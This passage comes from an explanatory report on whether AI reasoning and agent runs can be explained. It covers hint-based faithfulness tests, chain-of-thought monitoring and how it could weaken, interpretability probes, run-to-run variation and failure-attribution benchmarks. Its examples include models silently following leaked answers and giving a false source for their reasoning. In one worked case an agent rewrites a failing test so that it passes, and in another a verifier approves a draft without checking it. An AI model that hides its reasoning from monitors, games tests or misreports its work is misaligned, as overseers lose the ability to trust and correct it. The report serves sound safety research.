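Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public parameters, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was almost unrelated to model size, but it also varied with the hint.

| Planted hint | Share of changed answers where the chain of thought acknowledged it |
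|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag contains an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a later version of the model and a more lenient judge may explain the difference. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication on thirty models, supports the last explanation. The rate of disclosure in DeepSeek-R1's transcripts was much higher with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge than with the older Claude 3 Opus, which gave a rate close to Chen and colleagues' figure. Young's own results also depended on how disclosure was judged. For the professor hint, a method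 that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 97.3%, while a judge assessing whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 53.9%. The two rates can differ because a chain of thought can mention the professor and still present the answer as the model's own conclusion.

These percentages are therefore poor measures of how honest a particular model is. The evidence that models sometimes follow a hint without disclosing it is much stronger, since the replications found this across many models and with different judges.

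The thirty-model replication also found that every model disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that the model sometimes got right without help reduced it to 19 points, but every model still had a gap. If this also holds outside multiple-choice tests, models are less likely to disclose a leaked answer when it is correct, which is also when the result gives no reason for suspicion.

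Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard test questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a sensible-looking argument each time, it probably chose at least one of the answers before producing the argument for it. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

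### Incomplete or unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test does not distinguish a false explanation from an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any short text about it must leave things out.

They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer then changed, the text had mattered, even though it never mentioned the hint. In many settings this happened in more than 20% of cases, and in one it reached 60%. They also sampled many chains of thought for the same question and calculated how likely it was that at least one of *k* would mention the hint:

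1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here *n* is the number of samples in which the model followed the hint, *c* is the number of those that mention it, and C counts the possible selections. If 2 of 10 samples mention the hint, the chance of seeing at least one mention is 20% with one sample and 67% with four. For the professor hint, the small model Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% with 16 samples, while the two other small models stayed below 50%. For the data tag and the black squares, extra samples made little difference.

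This shows that the hint test alone can't prove a chain of thought false. That finding is less useful to the programmer, who normally sees one chain of thought from one run. If that text leaves out the reason for the edit, she doesn't learn what she wanted to know, regardless of whether the text is unfaithful or only incomplete.

### When the clue takes some working out

The planted hints were also very easy to use. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything, so the experiments mostly tested whether models habitually report their reasons. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested clues that a model has to work out. METR chose mathematics problems that the models could not solve, with whole-number answers they were unlikely to guess, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. It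 then measured how well each model could decode each clue without a chain of thought.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. The text plausibly left out both the decoding steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. Requiring only one of the two is a weaker standard than Chen and colleagues' test. In a made-up example from METR, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. The text includes every step of the calculation but gives a false source for it. When METR checked only whether the text mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even on hard clues.

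A model's written reasoning may be enough for someone checking on the model. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, and decide whether the first model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it had not. It did nearly as well on clues simple enough to use without any written reasoning.

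Even this accuracy would produce many false alarms if misconduct were rare. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 runs involved cheating, a monitor with these rates would catch about 99 of them and also flag about 376 honest runs, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. The models often ignored the clues, so METR had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get them to rely on them. This prompt may have made the models write about the clues more than usual.

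Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. With simple hints, the models silently chose the hinted wrong option 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it without a hint. With harder hints, the increase was at most 5 points. One of the harder hints was to number the letters from A = 0 and give the letter at position (X + D) mod 4, which is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. Nearly all the models could decode the harder hints when asked to, so inability is unlikely to be the main reason for the smaller increase, but they may have been less likely to use a hint that takes more work to decode.

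Dhoot also found that most models needed a chain of thought to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A more capable model may therefore not need steps that a weaker one has to write out, and a reader cannot tell this from the text. For now, models usually write the steps anyway. Even on hints they could decode without writing, they hid their use of the hint in fewer than 30% of the cases where they followed it. But Dhoot notes that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

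### Monitoring and its decline

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues published a joint statement by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They proposed that developers use automated monitors to read chains of thought and flag signs of misconduct, so that a person or another program could block or review the action. A monitor can work from an incomplete account of the model's reasoning if the text contains enough evidence, and models that misbehaved in tests had often written sentences such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues also expected that the most serious harms, such as sabotage planned in advance and hidden from detection, would usually require so much reasoning that the model would have to write some of it down.

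"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warns that developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. Longer training that rewards only correct answers could let chains of thought drift away from readable language. Rewarding chains of thought that look safe could teach models to write safe-looking text without changing what they do. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything. The paper therefore asks developers to measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and publish the results.

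*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. In an intervention test, researchers change the input and check whether a monitor can infer from the text why the model's behaviour changed. In a process test, they set a problem with a known set of possible solutions, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor looks for evidence that the model's decision used a known property of the output. DiffusionGemma, which refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing it token by token, scored about as well as the ordinary Gemma model, so an unusual architecture does not always make a model harder to monitor.

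OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that this underscored the need for auditing methods beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. If those flags depended partly on chains of thought, some of the drop in flags could reflect poorer detection.

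Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) discusses reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Looping lets a model take more steps before it has to write anything, which weakens the architectural argument for monitoring. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, but they were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

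### What users can read

Most users of the leading commercial models cannot read the chain of thought. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, and all the GPT and Gemini models tested, supply only a summary of their reasoning. The programmer likewise receives a short summary and an encrypted block from Codex. Users can generally read the full chain of thought of models with public parameters.

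Information can also be lost when a model's reasoning is summarized. The same replication found that the newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely disclosed them. But the judge saw only summaries, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this result whether mention of the hints was missing from the reasoning itself or only from the summaries.

A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. In Young's experiments, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers leave out most of the working, including the hint. In either case, the programmer cannot rely on the agent's closing message to learn why it changed the test.

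Providers have commercial reasons to hide chains of thought, but there is also a safety argument for it. Korbak and colleagues point out that publishing the text would create legal and reputational pressure to train it to look harmless, which would make it less useful to monitors. They make no recommendation either way. The argument is reasonable, but hiding the text leaves users dependent on the provider's own monitoring. OpenAI says it monitors full trajectories, including chains of thought, in its internal use of Astra and has added similar monitoring whenever customers' agents use tools.

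### Checking reports against activations

Researchers with access to the activations can look for reasoning that the model never writes down. Some methods translate activations directly into language. Barez and colleagues describe Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to explain its activations, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to put activations into words. Researchers need to test these descriptions for faithfulness, as they would any other explanation.

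Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a simpler method that produces a ranked list of words. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either now or later. They measure how a small change in the running total at layer ℓ would alter the total at the final layer, and average this over later positions and 1,000 prompts. If the resulting matrix is J and the activations are *h*, the lens computes

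softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where *W* converts the final activations into token scores and "norm" rescales them. The averaging is meant to remove effects that are peculiar to one prompt.

The researchers first checked the lens against the model's reports by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction in the activations with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

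They also tested the lens on intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down, like the one from Dallas to Texas in the circuit-tracing example. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens applied to Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later and later layers, all before the model had written anything.

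Tests of introspection measure whether a model can report its own internal state correctly. The simplest tests compare the report with a later result. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Reports about reasons are harder to check. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a carrying step that researchers could not find in the computation.

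Gurnee and colleagues tested introspection by adding a known concept to a model's activations. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model processed the question, it reported lightning, and it named the injected concept in most trials. This is good evidence that such reports can depend on the activations, but it doesn't show that they are generally reliable. In one version, the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves, including a claim to have detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", although nobody had implanted that concept. The word already ranked high in the lens while the model was processing the question.

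The lens is also incomplete. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the directions it uses account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that much of the computation outside these directions affects what a model does, but the model can't report it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said French when asked which language a passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. If the web shop agent's tendency to alter tests works in the same automatic way, it could affect the edit without showing up in the chain of thought, the agent's later explanation or the lens.

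## How opacity grows when a model acts over many steps

Circuit tracing and the hint test both examine one output at a time. An agent produces a long series of outputs, and most of them become input to later steps. So an investigator who wants to find out why the web shop agent rewrote the test also has to explain what the agent wrote earlier in the run.

### The agent loop, written out

At step *t* of a run, the model receives a context cₜ, which is the text in its prompt. It outputs an action aₜ, which includes any reasoning it writes as well as its tool call. The environment, meaning the files, programs and websites the agent works with, returns an observation oₜ. The scaffold then builds the next context:

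aₜ ~ π(cₜ)

oₜ = E(sₜ, aₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = S(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

Here π is the model, and ~ means that the software draws the action at random from the probabilities the model computes. E is the environment, sₜ is its state at that moment, and S is the scaffold.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied scaffolds that only append to the context, so that at step *t* it consists of

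cₜ = c₁, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁.

At step 50, the agent's context contains 49 earlier actions, all produced by the same black box. An explanation of action 50 that cites action 12 is incomplete until someone explains action 12, which may in turn depend on action 3. The agent's observations also depend partly on the model, since its actions determine which files it opens.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, found this dependence in a working agent. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites and gave it a list of the possible actions on each page. When they corrupted the list with random noise, the model's choice changed only if the list was its only source. In half of the steps with a valid action, the agent had already used the same value earlier in the run and recovered it from the record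 of its own actions. An investigator who looked only at the current page would have missed that record.

### One misreading, followed through a run

Suppose a customer of the web shop orders goods for 60 euros with a 15% discount code, and the tax is 20%. The correct total is 61.20 euros, but the shop ignores the discount and charges 72. The test expects 61.20, so it fails. The agent's run might then go like this:

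1. At step 3, the agent opens a documentation page with a worked example that comes to 72 euros. The example concerns an expired code. The model overlooks this and writes, "The documentation gives 72 as the correct total."
2. At step 8, it opens the pricing file, works out that the file produces 72, and writes that the file is correct.
3. At step 15, the context is nearly full, and the scaffold replaces the history with a summary: "Pricing code matches documentation. Test expects an outdated total."
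4. At step 20, the agent changes the test to expect 72, and all tests pass.

After step 3, each action is sensible given what the context contains. An investigator with perfect tools who examined only step 20 would find that the model changed the test because the test's total was marked as outdated in the summary. This correct explanation wouldn't help the programmer prevent a repeat, because the mistake happened 17 steps earlier and the summary no longer mentions an expired code.

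In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in which an error in perception at step *t* limits the agent's reasoning at *t* + 2, affects its choice of tool at *t* + 4 and leads to a failure at *t* + 7. They argue that explaining why an agent chose each action does not explain why the whole run failed.

### What each part of the system adds

Better logs could recover most of the text lost in a run, but this would help more with some parts of the system than others.

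Tool results come from outside the model. If an agent reads the number 72 on a documentation page, nothing in the model's parameters explains why the page contains that number, and the page may have changed by the time an investigator opens it. A log that stores the full result of every tool call preserves what the tool returned. If the scaffold shortens long results before passing them to the model, the log should include both versions so that an investigator can check whether a word such as "expired" was cut before the model received the text.

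Some agents also keep a memory, a store of notes that they search in later runs. If the web shop agent saved "correct total is 72" in March, a run in June could begin with the mistake in its context, and the June trace would show the note but not the misreading behind it. Zhu and colleagues write that interpretability tools do not reveal which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. With a log of every write and retrieval, and the run in which each happened, the investigator could trace the note to the March run. She would also need a copy of the memory as it was in June to find out what the agent failed to retrieve.

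When a scaffold summarizes a long context, as Codex does, the model loses whatever the summary leaves out. An investigator who has the full history can compare it with the summary and see what is missing. But a model usually writes the summary, so the investigator must also explain why the model left that information out. Researchers know little about how much summaries change an agent's behaviour. Bjarnason and colleagues note that production systems widely use methods that shorten the context, but they deliberately chose scaffolds that do not and left the question to future work.

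An agent can also delegate a subtask to another agent and receive only a short report. If a second agent had read the documentation, the first might have seen only "Checked the docs: total should be 72." The investigator would need the second agent's complete trace and a record of which request started it. Zhu and colleagues say few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning, intermediate states or messages between agents. When a system serves many users at once, the logs must also separate their requests, or an investigator can't tell which actions belong to which run.

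Scaffold rules are easy to overlook because the model may never mention them, or even receive them as text. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that tests car infotainment systems. When repeated runs of the same test ended differently, it was mainly because some had reached a retry or step limit. Runs of the same test that reached a verdict always agreed. A trace containing only the model's text might not show that a limit had ended the run.

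The scaffold can greatly affect how well an agent performs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2, an open programming model, on the same 500 software problems with two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other. Logging works best for the scaffold, because it is ordinary software and its developer can store the exact version and settings used in each run. But someone would still have to change the scaffolds' features one at a time to find out which caused the gap.

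### How errors in an explanation compound

Suppose an investigator with all these logs explains each step correctly with probability *p*, and her errors are independent. Her account of a run of *n* steps is then entirely correct with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of explaining one step correctly | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
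| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Current methods fall far short of a 0.99 success rate per step, since Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts.

The calculation is too pessimistic if only a few steps matter. If the outcome of a 100-step run depends on ten of them, an investigator who knows which ten has a 0.90 chance of explaining them all. Some evidence suggests that many differences between steps are harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks. The details of their tool calls, such as search terms and date formats, varied considerably, but this variation did not predict whether the agent succeeded. However, it is hard to know in advance which steps matter. Step 3 of the web shop run, for example, looks like routine reading.

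Agents can also correct their own errors. If the agent had later opened the list of valid codes and noticed that the code in the example had expired, the misreading might not have affected the final edit. An investigator can likewise correct her explanation of an earlier step when a later step makes no sense under it.

Dependent errors make the result worse in a way the table does not show. If one wrong explanation causes the investigator to misunderstand every later step, the chance of a perfect account of 100 steps is still 0.37, but the average number of wrongly explained steps rises from 1 to about 37. An agent's own errors can also cluster this way. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the greatest variation between runs on complex tasks involving several applications, and attributes this to early differences that compound at later decisions.

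### Why a second run may differ from the first

An investigator can test an explanation by changing one thing and repeating the run, but an agent may behave differently on a second run even when she changes nothing.

One reason is that the software draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each token's score by the temperature *T* before converting the scores to probabilities:

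pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and over 99% at 0.2. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, since rounding removes the 0.1 when the computer adds it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

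Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that differences between runs come mainly from batching, although many engineers had blamed processors finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the software picks.

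Thinking Machines, an AI company, demonstrated the effect with a large open model from the Qwen family. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the change, even after some optimization, compared with 26 seconds without it.

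*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors, like batching, can change a model's responses. In reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

Even a perfectly repeatable model would behave differently in a changed environment. A website may have new content, and the agent itself may have altered the files. In the web shop, the agent has already rewritten the test, so the investigator would have to restore the original before repeating the run. She could instead replay the recorded tool results, but only until the agent made a call it had not made the first time, because that call would have no recorded result.

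An investigator who sets an agent's temperature to 0 can change the behavior she is studying. With one of Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds, the programming model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0. If customers use an agent at 1.0, testing it at 0 may reveal little about the mistakes they encounter.

### How much runs vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation in 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real programming problems with automatic tests. They ran three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, repeating each combination ten times. The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repetitions. The variation persisted at a temperature of 0 and was sometimes larger.

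A user who gives an agent one task may face much more uncertainty than these ranges suggest. DeepSWE-preview, run with the scaffold used in its training, solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt. The expected share solved at least once in five attempts was 52.9%, but the agent solved only 15.5% in all five. On many problems, it therefore succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

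The runs usually diverged early. With DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at a temperature of 0. In one example at temperature 0, the task was to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical in both runs, but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, examined the code more carefully and solved the problem.

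Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that the small difference cascaded into opposite outcomes. But two runs cannot show that the wording was the cause, because either could have gone another way at many later tokens. To test this, someone would have to restart from token 94 many times with each wording and compare how often the agent succeeded.

Newer models also vary between runs of the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it, and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models. The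 models tended to use similar types of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Other studies found that repeated runs mostly agreed. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a set of database tasks three times with each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome every time on 93% of the tasks, including 28% that it always failed, compared with 78% to 79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports only modest variation across three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on planning and optimization problems. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of an agent memory system differed by at most 13 correct answers out of 1,540.

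An agent's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 500 problems, its overall score would typically stay within about 2 points of 50%, even though nobody could predict the result of any one problem. Someone comparing two models can reasonably rely on the overall score, but the web shop's programmer, who has one bug to fix and usually runs the agent once, can't use it to predict whether that run will succeed.

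Outcomes also seem to become less consistent as tasks require more steps. In *ARIA*, tests that needed one to three steps had the same outcome in all five runs, while those that needed more than seven were less stable. The comparison covered only six tests, so it is weak evidence.

### Explaining a run with methods built for one token

Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token. It remains difficult to identify and summarize the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, agents made an average of about 31 tool calls per run. If each call took 100 tokens, an investigator would need about 3,100 attribution graphs, one for each token, to cover the calls alone. She would then have to combine these graphs to explain a change such as "the agent came to distrust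 the test", which did not happen at any single token.

Zhu and colleagues doubt that explanations of separate components can be combined. A map of important pixels, a list of important words and a log of tool calls have no common scale, so an investigator cannot use them to decide whether perception or tool choice contributed more to a failure. They also argue that Shapley values do not suit agents whose parts all depend on one another. If a run could succeed only when every part worked, each part would get an equal share of the credit.

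Aghzal and colleagues used several methods at once to try to explain why their web agent often chose actions that did not exist on the page. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, for example, it tried to type into a search box that was not on its list of possible actions. Of the 2,071 actions they recorded in 300 runs, 32.6% were invented in this way.

A linear probe predicted these errors from the model's activations before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance). Adding a direction derived from a probe to the activations corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If these rates held for all 2,071 actions, the number of invalid actions would fall from about 675 to about 200. A corrected action could still be wrong for the task, because the study counted an action as invented only if it was not on the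 list.

The search for a circuit was much less successful. Aghzal and colleagues tried many combinations of strengthening some attention heads and weakening some MLPs, but the best corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Existing sparse autoencoders gave them no interpretable features that explained the errors. The direction that had worked well also lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. They could therefore control the behaviour in one setting but not explain it.

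Aghzal and colleagues also had trouble finding runs to compare. Circuit research often uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, but two steps in a web agent's work can differ in the page, the task and the history. They tried to create matching pairs by taking the agent's chosen action off the list of options. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were too different to compare. The study used a small model and at most ten interactions per task, so longer runs with larger models would probably be harder to study.

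Other researchers work from the trace instead of the activations. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark that converts different agents' records of instructions, reasoning, tool results and memory into a common format. An attribution method has to find the main cause of a behaviour or reconstruct a chain of causes over several steps. This approach suits the web shop case better because it aims to connect step 20 with step 3. But it treats the model as a black box, so it could identify the misreading without explaining why it happened.

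### Whether agents are easier to inspect

Agents are arguably less opaque than models that give a single answer. When a model answers a question directly, all the intermediate work takes place in its activations. An agent such as Codex works from its prompt at each step, so whatever one step passes to the next must go through the context, files or some other stored record, most of which people can read. A tool call is also more trustworthy than a model's description of its behaviour, because the scaffold carries out the call. For example, if the trace contains an edit to the test file, the agent edited the test, even if it claims otherwise in its final message.

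A complete trace of an agent's steps allows some checks that a final answer does not. Rabanser and colleagues searched complete traces of simulated customer service for broken rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity. In such a case, the final booking might look normal. The researchers used a language model to judge the traces and acknowledge that it may be unreliable.

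Yagubyan found that variation in an agent's tool calls can be a warning sign of failure, even without an answer key. When an agent used nearly the same sequence of tools each time it repeated a task, it succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied more. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if the agent used all the required tools. The tasks were also short, and the tools were simulated.

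The argument is weaker when applied to the reasons for an action. A written plan is model output and may omit what influenced the action, as the hint experiments showed for chains of thought. Providers may also encrypt the reasoning that passes between steps. Aghzal and colleagues' probe succeeded, which suggests that information relevant to the choice was present before the model wrote any text, although the probe may only have detected that a page was difficult. A single answer also involves fewer decisions that need explaining, though it offers less to read.

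An investigator can use the readable context to test causes without access to activations. She could restart the web shop run from the point after step 3, replace "The documentation gives 72 as the correct total" with a correct reading of the page, and let the agent continue 50 times, then do the same with the original sentence. If the agent repaired the pricing file much more often after the correction, that would be strong evidence that the misreading led to the rewritten test. She would have to correct every copy of the mistake, since an agent can recover a value from elsewhere in its history. She would also need the same model version, the same scaffold and the shop's files as they were at step 3.

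## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

The investigator who planned to restart the web shop run after step 3 already suspected that step, but usually she would have only a failed run and its trace. Finding the component and the step responsible for a failure is called failure attribution. To test how well an investigator, usually a language model, does this, researchers collect failed runs, ask experts to mark the responsible step in each, and count how often the investigator picks the same one.

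This test can measure how transparent a trace is. If the same investigator finds fewer of the marked steps after part of the trace is deleted, the deleted part contained information that helped find them. A low score alone is weaker evidence that the trace is opaque, because a poor investigator can fail even with a good trace.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, they choose the earliest. With *Z* = 1 for a failed run and *Z* = 0 for a successful one, the responsible step of a failed run is

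t* = min { t : Z(run with step t corrected) = 0 }.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min { t : Z(steps 1 to t, then c) = 1 for every possible continuation c }.

Suppose a user asks a team of agents when a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1934. The run goes like this:

1. The planner asks the researcher for the date.
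2. The researcher finds no source and invents the year 1932.
3. The writer drafts an answer that gives 1932.
4. The verifier, whose job is to check every fact against a source, approves the draft without checking.
5. The planner sends the answer.

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have made the run succeed, so the earliest decisive error is the researcher's at step 2. But failure was not yet inevitable then, because the verifier could still have caught the invented date. Under the second definition, the verifier is therefore responsible at step 4. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a similar example.

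Both answers could help a developer. Fixing the researcher would prevent this kind of invention, while fixing the verifier would also catch false facts from other agents. However, an investigator who named step 2 would be marked right under one definition and wrong under the other for the same trace.

Neither definition settles every case. The first works only if people agree on which steps count as mistakes, since the run might also have succeeded if the planner had written "Quote your source" at step 1. The second, taken literally, would often point to the end of a run. The planner could have rechecked the date at step 5, so failure was not strictly inevitable until it sent the answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering whose job it was to catch the error, which also requires judgement. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so a correction may make only some repetitions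 succeed, and neither definition specifies how many would be enough.

### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues published their dataset, Who&When, in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. One system was Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people had designed by hand. The rest were teams of agents that a program had assembled, each for a single task. The tasks were questions with known answers, many of which required web searches. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took them about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

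The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to search the logs in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In binary search, it predicts which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains. The table shows the results when the model was not given the correct answer to the task.

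| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

For the generated teams, all three methods found the step less often than random guessing would have. Guessing does fairly well there because those runs have at most ten steps. The best average for finding the agent was 53.5%, from the all-at-once method, and the best for finding the step was 14.2%, from the step-by-step method. Both averages include tests where GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task. On Magentic-One's longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the responsible steps.

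Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the step, partly because an agent usually acts several times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a guess can name the right agent but the wrong step. In the web shop, one agent did everything, so the programmer would learn nothing from being told which agent was at fault.

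Poor answers about single runs can still be useful when combined across many runs. Zhang and colleagues counted which agent each method blamed across all the Magentic-One failures, and every method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. This would help Magentic-One's developers decide what to improve first, but not help a user with one failed run.

### What a fuller trace adds

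The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone in at least 21% of the benchmark's runs. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from the programming agent SWE-Agent, Magentic-One, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task. Each trace includes the full input and output of every step, the tool results, and information about the system, such as its prompts, tools and code.

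GPT-4o received the traces, the correct answers or test results, and tools for looking up individual steps. With full traces, it found the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the faulty step in 30.3%. Parts of the traces were then removed.

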